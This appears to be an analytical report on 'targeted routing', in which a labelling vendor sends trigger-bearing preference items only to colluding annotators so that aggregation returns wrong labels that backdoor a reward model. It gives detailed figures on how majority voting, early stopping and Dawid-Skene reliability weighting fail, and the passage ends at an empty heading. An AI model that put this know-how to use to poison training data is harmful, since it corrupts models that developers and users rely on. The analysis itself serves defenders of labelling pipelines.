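# Targeted task routing to colluding annotators and the failure of majority voting

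## Redundant labelling and who decides which annotator sees which item

Companies train large language models partly on human judgements. A person reads a prompt and two possible answers and labels the better one, and the company uses many thousands of these labels to train its model to give answers people prefer. Much of this work goes to outside firms. The organisation that buys the labels and trains on them is the client, the firm that recruits the people is the vendor, and the people are annotators. Because any annotator makes mistakes, clients often pay for several judgements of the same prompt and keep the answer that most annotators chose.

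Targeted routing is an attack on redundant labelling. Whoever decides which annotators see which prompts sends selected prompts only to colluders, people who have agreed beforehand to give a particular wrong answer. Their votes match, so the majority is wrong, and a client that treats agreement as a sign of quality doesn't notice the error. An attacker can use such labels to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular word, phrase or topic, called the trigger.

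### One item from prompt to training set

Suppose a client wants its model to refuse requests for help with fraud. It takes a prompt that asks for a forged doctor's note and has its current model write two answers. Answer A declines, and answer B supplies the note. The prompt and its two answers form one item, the unit of work that annotators label. The client uploads the item to the vendor with several thousand others and a page of instructions, and the vendor's software puts it in a queue.

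A person or a software rule must decide which annotators will label each item. This decision is called the assignment. Suppose three annotators are assigned an item with two answers, A and B. Each annotator reads both answers and votes for one. Collecting several votes on the same item is called redundancy. An aggregation rule then reduces the votes to one label. The simplest rule is majority voting, which chooses the answer with more than half of the votes. If the votes are A, A and B, the item enters the client's training set with a preference label, which records A as the better answer.

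Someone might want to falsify a label because labels influence how the main model is trained. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into four stages. The developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on example conversations, collects preference labels, trains a reward model on those labels, and uses the reward model to train the main model. The reward model is a function r(p, x) that takes a prompt p and an answer x and returns a number. Training adjusts it so that r(p, chosen answer) > r(p, rejected answer). In the last stage, the reward model scores new answers that no annotator reads, so an error it learned from a few labels can spread well beyond the items those labels came from. Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with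 no record of who voted or how the votes split.

In the attack that Rando and Tramèr studied, a malicious annotator writes harmful prompts, adds a secret word such as "SUDO" to the end of each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants to produce a reward model that ranks answers normally unless the secret word appears, in which case it reverses the ranking. In the dataset they used, a single annotator both wrote each prompt and ranked its two answers, so nobody else voted on the attacker's items. They mention in a footnote that giving the two jobs to different people could make the process more robust. Redundant labelling is a stronger version of the same idea, because other people also vote on the item the attacker wants to corrupt.

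### Why three votes beat one

Redundant labelling can reduce errors because a majority vote can be right more often than a single annotator. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Adding two annotators cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and with five annotators it drops below 6%. This only works if annotators do better than chance. When there are two possible answers, voting doesn't help if annotators are right half the time, and it increases the error rate if they are usually wrong.

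The multiplication is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. That is, once the true answer to an item is fixed, learning that one annotator got it wrong must not change the odds that another did. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, state this assumption as much of the statistical work on aggregation does, by writing the probability of all the votes, given the true labels, as a product with one factor for each annotator on each item. They also assume that each annotator is equally accurate on every item and that every annotator labels every item, so nobody has to decide who sees which item.

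A badly worded prompt that misleads honest annotators in the same way partly breaks the independence assumption, but colluders break it completely. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) gives the smallest example, in which two of three annotators always submit the same label and majority voting therefore always returns it. The damage depends on where the shared label comes from. If the pair copy one honest judgement that is right 80% of the time, so is the majority, and the client has paid three times for one opinion. If they toss a coin, the majority is right half the time. If they have agreed on the wrong answer, the majority is always wrong, however careful the third annotator is.

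Song and colleagues point out that most methods for combining votes assume annotators are independent. They list three forms of collusion, drawn from earlier work: people who label together and submit one answer, people who copy from others, and one person using several accounts, known as Sybil accounts. A colluder may also work honestly most of the time and collude on only a fraction of items, which makes the pattern harder to spot. An annotator who labels ordinary items carefully and lies only when the trigger appears departs from the standard model in two ways, because their accuracy varies with the item and their errors coincide with those of their partners.

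Collecting three votes per item is common but far from universal. Ground Truth, the labelling service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, defaults to three for text classification and five for drawing boxes around objects in images, according to AWS's *Annotation consolidation*. For classification, Ground Truth uses reliability weighting rather than a plain majority. It estimates each annotator's accuracy and takes that into account. Elsewhere the default is a single vote, and the client has to request and pay for more.

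### Who assigns the work

On an open platform, clients post work and software connects them with a large pool of eligible workers. For years the standard example was Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers picked the tasks that interested them and researchers ran many of their experiments on label quality. It shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

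On Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research and AI data work, the client sets the number of votes and the conditions of entry, and the platform's software picks the individuals. Prolific's *Taskflow* describes a procedure in which the client uploads a list of web addresses, each leading to a portion of the dataset, and sets the number of participants for each; the default is one. The software fills the places in rotation, or at random if the client prefers, and never sends a participant to the same address twice. The client can look up afterwards which address each submission came from. Prolific's *Get Started* describes a second method, in which the client sets how many tasks each participant receives and gets back every response with a participant number, a task number and a time. Clients can also restrict who takes part. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi,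 Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) counted more than 100 demographic filters on Prolific, and described platforms that admit workers based on past approval rates or qualification tests.

A client that runs its own labelling tool can control all of the routing, including which person labels each item. HumanSignal's *Project settings* describes two modes for the company's tool, Label Studio. In automatic mode, the software gives items to any available project member until each item has the required number of votes. It can also test annotators on gold items, which have a known correct label, and add annotators one at a time when the first votes disagree. In manual mode, a manager chooses who labels each item, and switching to this mode turns off both the tests and the extra votes. HumanSignal's *How to Configure Task Assignment Settings for Optimal Workflow* recommends automatic mode when "any two"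 annotators will do and manual mode when an item must go to two particular people.

Potato, another annotation tool, assigns items at random by default, with a target of three votes on each. Potato's *Task Assignment* also describes a mode that restricts an item to particular annotators, who can be named in the item's data. An administrator can change the assignment strategy during a project, and the change takes effect immediately. These options have legitimate uses. Some studies need the same people back for a second round, and others benefit from sending questions about economics to annotators who have done well on economics. Another Potato setting matches annotators to topics in this way, with a default pass mark of 70% that the client can change. Targeted routing therefore requires no special software, because matching items to people by content is an ordinary feature of labelling tools.

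A client who uses a managed vendor hands this machinery over to the vendor. Scale AI's *Project Setup Glossary* describes the division of labour for Rapid, a service from one of the larger vendors. The client uploads the data, defines the labels, writes the instructions and launches batches. Scale's workforce does the labelling. Scale trains the labellers, tests them without their knowledge, removes those who do badly, promotes others to reviewer and manages a special pool of trusted labellers. In the consensus pipeline, one of several on offer, Scale collects three attempts at each task. According to Scale AI's *Project Overview*, a project can also determine which workers may do certain classes of task. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that Scale and comparable full-service firms used assignment strategies of some kind, but that the details were not available. None of this is a sign of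 misconduct at Scale or any other firm, but it means that a client can buy three votes per item without any say in who provides them.

In some arrangements, one firm supplies the annotators and another assigns the tasks. According to AWS's *Workforces*, a Ground Truth customer could hire a vendor's annotators while Amazon's software sent them the tasks. AWS closed the service to new customers in July 2026, but existing customers can still use it (AWS, *Label verification and adjustment*).

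### What an attacker with control of the queue can see and do

The attacker in targeted routing is anyone on the vendor's side who can set assignments. That may be the firm's management, an employee with administrator rights, or a subcontractor handling part of the work. A subcontractor has less power than the other two because it controls only its own share of the queue. It can decide an item outright only if the vendor lets it supply most of the votes on that item.

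Whoever assigns items to annotators can read the items and search them for the trigger. They can usually also see how each annotator has performed, which votes have come in and whether those votes agree. They may be able to recognise gold items too. In Potato, for instance, a test question has a marker in its identifier, and a vendor that writes and serves the tests itself already knows which items they are. Gold items that the client mixes in unannounced are harder to identify.

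The same person can choose who labels an item, bring in a replacement when someone skips it, and keep or remove annotators. The safeguards in labelling software mostly restrict the people working under that person. According to HumanSignal, Label Studio's strict limit on votes per item, accuracy tests and automatic pauses do not apply to managers. Identity checks have a similar weakness. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes automated agents that verify the authenticity of every contribution. These should make Sybil accounts harder to run from outside, but because the vendor operates them, they offer less protection against whoever administers them.

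An attacker who controls the queue still cannot access the client's training code or change an honest annotator's vote. If the client supplies the prompts, the attacker also cannot add a secret word to them the way Rando and Tramèr did, and has to use a trigger that already occurs in the data, such as a product name or a topic. This restriction does not apply if annotators write the prompts. The colluders need only one standing rule, which is to prefer the answer that complies whenever the prompt mentions a certain subject. That rule covers every targeted item, meaning every item whose label the attacker wants to be wrong.

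Annotators who have made the same pact but cannot choose their items meet on a given item only by chance under random assignment. Most of the time, a colluder who gives the agreed wrong answer is alone among honest annotators, loses the vote and leaves a disagreement on record. The group also cannot easily tell when it has a majority, since Label Studio by default shows annotators only the tasks waiting for them, and even with wider access they cannot see who else labelled an item. Colluders do better when they have some choice of items. On a marketplace where workers select their own tasks, they can arrange to take the same ones, and where a tool allows skipping, they can skip items until one with the trigger comes up. Even then, they compete with honest annotators for places on that item, whereas someone who runs the queue can keep honest annotators off it altogether.

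### Incidents and experiments

There is no known, publicly documented case of a labelling vendor, or anyone inside one, routing chosen items to colluders to corrupt a client's model. There is also no known experiment that carries out the whole attack, from a manipulated queue through matching wrong votes and aggregation to a trained model with a working backdoor. The lack of known incidents is weak reassurance, because full-service vendors have disclosed little about how they assign work, and a client that keeps only the winning labels has no individual votes to check for signs of collusion.

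Researchers have studied training on false labels and voting among colluding annotators separately. Rando and Tramèr showed that false preference labels can plant a backdoor, but their attacker was a lone annotator whose labels nobody else checked. Song and colleagues modelled annotators who collude, but didn't include an adversary who decides which of them label the same item. Combining the two results requires an inference, though not a large one, because a training set of prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers looks the same whether a false label came from one unchecked annotator or from three who agreed.

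## How assignment control fills the votes on chosen items

Labelling software usually works out which annotators are eligible for an item, then picks from that group at random or in rotation. An attacker who controls assignment only has to change the eligibility rule for items that contain the trigger.

### From a rule about content to a group of voters

Honest projects often restrict who can label an item based on its content. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA did this for a public collection of more than 40,000 items with preference labels. The company divided the items into general, scientific, coding and multilingual subsets. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the scientific items, software engineering experience for the coding items and fluency in the language for the multilingual ones. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated,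 recruited and managed more than 6,400 people. The project required three to five votes per item.

Some research systems match people to items more finely. iCrowd, which Hettiachchi and colleagues review, estimates a person's accuracy on an item from their accuracy on similar items, then gives the item to the people with the highest estimates. In all these cases, the item's content determines which small part of the workforce supplies every vote on it.

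Targeted routing works the same way, with a different rule and a different list of people. If the trigger is the name of a medicine, the software checks each item for that name and offers matching items only to a short list of colluders. It offers all other items to the whole workforce, including the colluders, who label them honestly. For every item, the client receives three votes from three different annotators.

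### What colluders win under random assignment

The obvious comparison is with a vendor that employs the same colluders but assigns items at random. Let N be the number of annotators, K the number of colluders among them and n the number of votes on each item. If the software draws n different people at random, the chance that exactly x of them are colluders is

P(X = x) = C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

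where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a group of a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The chance of a colluding majority is the sum of these terms for every x greater than n/2.

In a pool of 1,000 annotators, 50 of whom collude, there are 166,167,000 possible groups of three to vote on an item. Of these, 1,163,750 contain two colluders and one honest annotator, and 19,600 contain three colluders. Colluders hold the majority in 1,183,350 groups, or about 0.71%. With five votes per item, they need at least three, and their chance of a majority falls to about 0.11%.

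If 250 items contain the trigger and each gets three votes, random assignment sends about 214 of them to no colluders and about 34 to one colluder and two honest annotators. The colluders get a majority on about 1.8 items. Full routing gives them a majority on all 250.

A lone colluder on an item can still do harm, because honest annotators make mistakes. If they are right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, at least one of the two honest annotators will err on 36% of such items and give the colluder a majority. Counting these cases, about 36 of the 250 labels come out wrong, compared with 26 if nobody colludes. Random assignment thus limits the colluders to about ten extra wrong labels.

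Colluders who can communicate may prefer to give wrong answers only when they hold a majority. *SERENE* (2024) models this behaviour in randomly chosen groups of untrusted servers that run computing jobs for clients. Annotators who did the same would not dissent on the 34 items where only one of them is assigned, but they would still win the vote on only about two items. They would also need to know who else was labelling each item, which ordinary annotators usually can't see.

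The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to get each item, which isn't true of real projects even when nobody is cheating. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) found large differences in how much each person labelled in four public datasets. In two of the four, people who labelled more tended to be less accurate. The colluders' share of the votes therefore matters more to a defender than their share of the headcount. If the 50 colluders each work twice as much as everyone else, they cast about 9.5% of the votes. Their chance of a majority on a three-vote item then rises from 0.71% to roughly 2.5%, which would still give them only about six of the 250 items.

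### How many people each attack needs

Under random assignment, the colluders' success depends on their share of the workforce. If 200 of the 1,000 annotators collude, they hold the majority on 10.4% of three-vote items and 5.7% of five-vote items. With an odd number of votes per item, they need exactly half the workforce to win half the items, since colluders and honest annotators are then equally likely to hold the majority. At a vendor with 10,000 annotators, that would take 5,000 colluders.

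With routing, two colluders can decide every targeted item that gets three votes, and three can decide every one that gets five, whether the vendor employs 100 people or 100,000. Routing can still work when the list of people who receive targeted items includes some honest annotators. If the software assigns each targeted item to three people chosen at random from a list of 60, 50 of them colluders, the colluders hold the majority on 93% of those items.

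Much of the relevant theory comes from volunteer computing, in which a project sends the same calculation to several strangers' computers and compares the results. In *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation*, Brun, Edwards and colleagues allow malicious machines to agree on the same wrong answer. But they assume that a server picks machines at random, and that whether a machine fails depends on the machine and not on the task. Colluders can therefore coordinate their answers but can't arrange to be assigned the same task. They acknowledge that redundancy doesn't improve reliability if all the machines fail on a task whenever one does. Targeted routing creates this situation on the targeted items and leaves the other items unaffected.

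The closest published parallel to a dishonest assigner comes from electronic voting. Bettinger, Barbero and Hasan (2022), in *Collusion-Resistant Worker Set Selection for Transparent and Verifiable Voting*, study a referendum system in which some voters also help compute the result. The organiser chooses these helpers and could handpick people who collude. Bettinger and colleagues propose a random draw that participants can verify, and use the hypergeometric formula to calculate the remaining risk. Similarly, in labelling, a client can use the 0.71% figure only if it has grounds to believe that the annotators were drawn at random. If the vendor could have picked them, the formula gives no upper limit on the risk.

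### How much labelling the colluders must do

Two people may be enough to win any one three-vote item, but to hold a majority on 250 such items, both must label all 250. To supply every vote, three people must each label all 250, for a total of 750 votes.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives average workloads for two preference datasets. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, roughly 1,000 annotators recruited through Scale AI labelled about 75 examples each. In MultiPref, 189 people recruited through Prolific labelled about 225 each. These averages don't show how much one person could label, but they suggest what workload would look normal. Someone who labelled 250 targeted items would have done more than three times the HelpSteer2 average and slightly more than the MultiPref average, not counting any ordinary items.

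Colluders also need time for each item. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues publish, annotators rate each answer on five scales, explain its helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, and briefly justify their preference. If this takes 15 minutes per item, 250 items take more than 62 hours. Colluders must also write plausible reasons for choosing the worse answer, which gives the client more to examine than a bare vote would.

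With a larger group, each colluder has fewer targeted items to label. If each colluder labels at most 75 items, ten people can supply all 750 votes, but they can't label anything else. With 50 colluders, each needs to label only 15 targeted items and can label 60 others honestly. Even so, under random assignment the average annotator in a workforce of 1,000 would see fewer than one targeted item, so 15 would stand out to anyone who knows the trigger and has the assignment records.

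### Every vote, a bare majority or the first votes

An attacker can fill all or only some of the places on an item. The number filled affects how many colluders the attack needs and what the client can see afterwards. The figures below assume two possible answers and honest annotators who are right 80% of the time.

| What the attacker controls | Colluders per item, three votes planned | Colluders per item, five votes planned | What the client sees on a three-vote item |
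|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 3 | 5 | Three matching votes, no dissent |
| A bare majority | 2 | 3 | One dissenting vote on 80% of targeted items |
| The first votes, when a disagreement triggers more | 2 | 3 | Two matching votes and no third vote |

When colluders cast every vote on an item, the record shows no disagreement. Three honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree unanimously on 52% of items, while the colluders agree on all of theirs, so targeted items look easier than ordinary ones. Unanimity does not prove collusion, however. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, describe a hummingbird photograph that four people independently label correctly, and point out that deleting their repeated answers would lose the right label. More elaborate aggregation does not necessarily help either. *Learning From Crowdsourced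 Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies colluding annotators as a particular danger to methods that assume independence, and colluders who always agree can make one another appear reliable.

A bare majority takes one fewer colluder than filling every vote on a three-vote item, and two fewer on a five-vote item, but honest annotators also see the item. On a three-vote item, the single honest annotator dissents whenever they answer correctly, so 80% of targeted items show a split vote, compared with 48% of ordinary ones. On a five-vote item, at least one of the two honest annotators dissents 96% of the time. The majority label is wrong in every case, but a client that keeps individual votes can investigate the split ones.

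Where annotators choose from more than two labels, colluders may not need a majority. In another example from Chen and colleagues, six people label a picture of a butterfly. Three submit "leaf", two of them by copying the third, while the others submit "butterfly" twice and "bird" once. "Leaf" wins with half the votes because the other votes are split. Preference labels with two options don't have this weakness, though scales with several degrees of preference have their own rules for combining votes.

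Some labelling schemes save money by buying further votes only after a disagreement. In one version, which Brun and colleagues call progressive redundancy, a system that plans for up to k votes first collects (k + 1)/2, the smallest possible majority, and stops if they all match. Otherwise it asks for the fewest extra votes that could settle the question. The final majority is as reliable as if all k votes had been collected from the start. In their example, where each machine is right 70% of the time and k is 19, the average number of votes falls to 14.2. For a three-vote plan with annotators who are right 80% of the time, it falls to 2.32.

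Closing an item early is safe only if the first voters are independent. If two colluders get the first two places on a three-vote item, they close it before any honest annotator sees it. The record doesn't look odd, since two honest annotators would also agree and close the item 68% of the time. The attacker therefore needs only two colluders to get a record with no dissenting vote, which would otherwise take three.

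Brun and colleagues' iterative redundancy method collects matching answers until it reaches a chosen level of confidence. With machines that are right 70% of the time, four matching answers give a confidence of about 97%. If all four come from colluders, the method gives the same confidence to a wrong answer.

Stopping early is an established practice in volunteer computing. *RIDGE*, by Budati, Chandra and Weissman, describes a common rule in BOINC, a widely used platform for such projects. The rule accepts a result as soon as a set number of answers match and deletes any copies of the task not yet handed out. Among labelling services, Hettiachchi and colleagues report that Toloka offered a feature that varied the number of votes per item. Label Studio can add annotators when the first votes disagree. Under a rule that accepts the first two matching answers out of several requested, colluders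 may win by answering faster than honest people.

Early stopping also removes evidence that a later investigation would need. The abstract of *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* calls simple majority voting "powerless" against colluding volunteers, and argues that identifying them takes at least three votes on each unit of work. If an item closes after two matching votes, an investigator has no third vote to compare them with.

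### Why more votes from the same vendor do little

Extra votes are very effective against colluders whom the vendor assigns to items at random. With 50 colluders among 1,000 annotators, the chance of a colluding majority is 0.71% with three votes, 0.11% with five and 0.017% with seven, so each extra pair of votes divides the risk by about six.

In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta found the same pattern in volunteer computing. If a project waits for m matching results and a fraction f of its machines are saboteurs, the error rate is roughly (cf)^m, where c lies between 1.7 and 4. The error rate shrinks exponentially as m grows, provided f is small. Sarmenta extrapolates that reaching one error in a million when f is 20% would multiply the work by more than 32.

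These results depend on every item being equally likely to reach a saboteur. With routing, everyone who sees a targeted item can be a colluder, even if colluders make up 5% or less of the workforce. For each extra pair of votes on an item, the attacker then needs one more colluder to keep a bare majority, or two more to control every vote. An attacker with 50 colluders could keep a bare majority on items with up to 99 votes.

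Adding votes also burdens the client more than the attacker, because the client doesn't know which items are targeted and must buy extra votes on every item. Suppose 250 of a dataset's 25,000 items are targeted. To go from three votes per item to five, the client must buy 50,000 more votes. The attacker needs only 250 more false votes, one per targeted item, to keep a bare majority.

Extra votes help somewhat, because an attacker with exactly two colluders can no longer decide a five-vote item alone. But an honest mistake may supply the third vote. If the vendor places both colluders on every targeted item alongside three honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time, at least one of the three will err on 49% of items, giving the colluders a majority. A majority of five such honest annotators would be wrong on fewer than 6% of items. Adding votes also means adding either conspirators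 or honest witnesses, and both make the attack harder to keep secret.

If a request for another vote on a suspicious item goes back into the vendor's queue, the rule that selected the first annotators can also select the next one. Buying more votes at the outset has the same weakness. An additional vote is most informative when someone outside the vendor's control chooses the annotator.

### When only ten people are qualified

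The calculation for 1,000 annotators doesn't apply to an item that only ten of them may label. For such an item, N is the number of eligible annotators and K is the number of colluders among them. For a pool of ten, the chance of a colluding majority under a fair random draw is as follows.

| Colluders in a pool of ten | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
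| 4 | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |

Three colluders in a general workforce of 1,000 would hold the majority on about one three-vote item in 55,000. If the same three belonged to a pool of ten, they would hold it on nearly one in five, without anyone manipulating the assignments. An attacker without access to the queue therefore has good reason to get people into a small specialist pool.

If colluders are spread through the workforce by chance, small pools concentrate the risk without raising the average. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators collude and ten people are qualified for some subject for reasons unrelated to the conspiracy. The average chance of a colluding majority on a three-vote item is still 0.71%, but about 91% of such pools contain at most one colluder and cannot produce one. All the risk is in the remaining 9%. The wrong labels therefore cluster in a few subjects, which is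 worse for the client if a trigger falls in one of them.

Pools of this size are plausible. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual subset that Wang and colleagues describe, or about 170 items. If ten people shared these items, with three votes on each, each person would label an average of 51. Suppose three of the ten collude and 40 of the items contain the trigger. Random assignment would give the colluders a majority on about seven of those 40 items, while targeted routing would give them a majority on all 40. Labeling all 40 would still keep each colluder within the average workload of 51 items.

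The client also has weaker evidence of collusion when the pool is small. In an honest pool of ten, each person would label about 12 of those 40 items, so a colluder who labels all 40 has a little over three times the expected number. In the workforce of 1,000, a colluder with 15 targeted items had 20 times the expected number. The vendor can also offer an innocent explanation, perhaps that the three were the only ones available or knew the subject best, which is especially hard to challenge if the vendor decides who counts as qualified.

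A small pool makes it affordable to ask most of its members. With seven votes per item, three colluders cannot form a majority on their own, however the vendor assigns the items. But if the vendor puts all three on a targeted item, a single mistake among the four honest annotators gives them the majority. If each honest annotator is 80% accurate, at least one of them errs on 59% of items.

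## Why reliability weighting raises the colluders' weight

Plain majority voting gives careless and careful annotators' votes equal weight. Reliability weighting, which Ground Truth uses for classification, gives accurate annotators' votes more weight. This works well against people who submit bad labels independently of one another. It fails against targeted routing because the software has no answer key and has to estimate accuracy from agreement, and colluders always agree on targeted items.

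### Estimating labels and accuracy together

A client usually knows neither the true labels, which would let it score each annotator directly, nor each annotator's accuracy, which would let it work out the most probable labels. The standard solution is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979. The software guesses the labels, scores the annotators against them, uses the scores to revise the labels, and repeats until the labels and scores barely change.

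In the simplest version there are two possible answers, A and B. Let a_i be the estimated probability that annotator i votes correctly, and let π be the estimated share of items on which A is the right answer. In the first step, the software calculates a score for each answer on each item:

S(A) = π × (a_i for everyone who voted A, multiplied together) × (1 − a_i for everyone who voted B, multiplied together)

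S(B) = (1 − π) × (1 − a_i for everyone who voted A, multiplied together) × (a_i for everyone who voted B, multiplied together)

The probability that A is right is then

P(A) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

In the second step, the software updates each annotator's accuracy:

a_i = (sum of the probabilities that i's votes were right) / (number of items i labelled)

A vote for A on an item where P(A) is 0.8 adds 0.8 to the sum. The new π is the average of P(A) over all items. The first round needs initial labels, which can come from the majority vote.

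Suppose π is 0.5, two annotators with estimated accuracies of 60% vote A, and one with an estimated accuracy of 90% votes B. Then S(A) = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018, and S(B) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072. B gets a probability of 80% and wins, although two of the three annotators chose A.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a fuller version to preference labels. Each annotator has a table with a row for each possible truth (A is better, B is better, or they tie) and a column for each possible vote. The table can capture habits such as declaring too many ties, but it doesn't include the subject of the prompt, so it can't represent someone who is generally accurate but lies about one medicine.

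The first step is closely related to weighted majority voting, in which the software adds up the weights of the annotators behind each answer and picks the larger total. Plain majority voting is the special case where every weight is 1. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, show that if the accuracies are known and the two answers are equally common, the best rule under the simple Dawid-Skene model is a weighted majority vote with

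weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

where ln is the natural logarithm. An annotator who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so their vote for B counts as evidence for A. A consistent liar is therefore as informative as an honest expert, provided the software can tell that they are lying.

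Reliability weighting can improve accuracy substantially when annotators err independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares aggregation rules with three, five or seven independent votes per item. With adversarial annotators present, Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 points without them. A simpler rule with one reliability weight per person barely improved on majority voting. With three votes, where one annotator can overrule the other two only by outweighing them combined, it gave the same results as majority voting.

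Gao and Zhou give a more extreme example, a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. If the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the crowd's size, majority voting is eventually no better than a coin toss. Dawid-Skene can still pick out the experts, and its error rate falls exponentially as their number grows.

### Three matching votes for the wrong answer

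In the earlier example of the forged doctor's note, answer A declines the request and answer B supplies the note. Suppose the vendor sends this item to three colluders, who all vote B. If π is 0.5 and each colluder has an estimated accuracy of 0.9, then

S(A) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

S(B) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645

P(B) = 0.3645 / 0.3650 = 99.9%

The colluders don't need especially good records. With estimated accuracies of 0.7, the correct label scores 0.0135 and the wrong label scores 0.1715, so the probability of the wrong label is still 93%.

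The error comes from multiplying the three accuracies as if three people had judged the item separately. The colluders settled on their answer before they saw the item, so their votes provide no evidence that B is better.

A client may also use the strength of agreement to decide how much each item counts in training. Huang and colleagues do this with direct preference optimization, a method that trains the main model on preference labels without a separate reward model. For each item, their software calculates each answer's share of the vote, weighted by reliability, and derives a consistency score s from it. The score is 1 when everyone with a preference agrees and 0 when the weighted vote splits evenly. The item's training weight is then

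½ × (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and λ is a setting that controls how sharply the weights differ. Three colluders who agree produce an s of 1 whatever their estimated accuracies are, so the false label gets the highest training weight available.

### How wrong labels improve a colluder's score

The second step of Dawid-Skene scores the colluders against labels they chose themselves. Suppose a colluder labels 900 ordinary items with 90% accuracy and gives the agreed wrong answer on 100 targeted items. The colluder is right on 810 of the 1,000 items, a true accuracy of 81%. If the software recovers the ordinary labels correctly but accepts the colluders' label on every targeted item, it counts 810 + 100 = 910 votes as right and estimates the colluder's accuracy at 91%.

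An honest annotator who is right 90% of the time on all 1,000 items gets an estimated accuracy of 90%. The colluder therefore gets a weight of 2.31, slightly more than the 2.20 given to an equally skilled honest annotator. At the colluder's true accuracy of 81%, the weight would be 1.45.

The result doesn't depend on the assumption about ordinary items, which only simplifies the arithmetic. When three annotators are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right on 97.2% of ordinary items. Scoring everyone against the majority raises both estimates by about a point, to 91% for the honest annotator and 91.9% for the colluder.

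Under random assignment, the same behaviour would lower the colluder's weight. A colluder who was assigned alongside two honest annotators on each targeted item, and outvoted every time, would have 100 votes marked wrong. The estimate would be 81%, which is correct, and the software would give this person's votes less weight on every other item too. Targeted routing raises the colluder's weight instead, because it removes the annotators whose disagreement would have lowered the estimate.

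The larger the share of targeted items in a colluder's work, the higher the estimate rises. If a colluder has accuracy a on ordinary items and a fraction f of their work consists of targeted items, then

true accuracy = a × (1 − f)

estimated accuracy = a × (1 − f) + f

For a colluder who is right on 90% of ordinary items, this gives the following results.

| Targeted share of the colluder's work | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight at true accuracy | Weight the colluder gets |
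|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 81% | 91% | 1.45 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 45% | 95% | −0.20 | 2.94 |
| 90% | 9% | 99% | −2.31 | 4.60 |

In the last row, the software gives the colluder's votes more than twice the weight of an honest annotator's, although it should treat them as evidence for the opposite answer.

In the earlier case of ten colluders who label only the 250 targeted items, every vote matches the accepted label, so their estimated accuracy is 100%. If 50 colluders share the work instead, each labeling 15 targeted items and 60 ordinary ones, targeted items make up a fifth of their work. If they are right on 90% of the ordinary items, their estimated accuracy is 92% and their true accuracy is 72%.

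A colluder with a high enough score can decide further items alone. Two honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.77. A colluder outweighs them once the colluder's estimated accuracy passes 94.1%. A colluder who is right on 90% of ordinary items reaches that level when targeted items make up more than about 41% of their work. The vendor could then place one colluder beside two honest annotators and get the wrong label, which majority voting would have prevented.

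The weighting formula affects this risk. Li and Yu warn that the logarithmic weight grows without limit as the estimated accuracy a approaches 100%, so it is risky when the estimates are noisy. Their method uses 2a − 1 when there are two possible labels, which means no one's weight can exceed 1. Two annotators with 80% accuracy then have a combined weight of 1.2, so a lone colluder can't outvote them. Gao and Zhou's version of Dawid-Skene keeps every estimate slightly away from 0 and 100%. Both precautions limit a single colluder's weight, but neither helps when colluders cast all the votes on an item.

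Dawid-Skene can go wrong even when every annotator is honest, if annotators are better at some items than others. In an example from Gao and Zhou, half the annotators are 80% accurate on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, while the other half do the reverse. Because most items are common, Dawid-Skene gives the most weight to the annotators who guess on the rare ones. In a large project with 10,000 items, 100 of them rare, Gao and Zhou's result implies at least a 30% chance of 13 or more errors. Majority voting gives both groups equal weight, and its error rate falls exponentially as more annotators vote.

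Targeted items resemble the rare type in this example, except that colluders always mislabel them. Majority voting works in the honest version because both groups vote on every item. Under full routing, only colluders vote on targeted items, so majority voting fails too.

### Adding an honest dissenter

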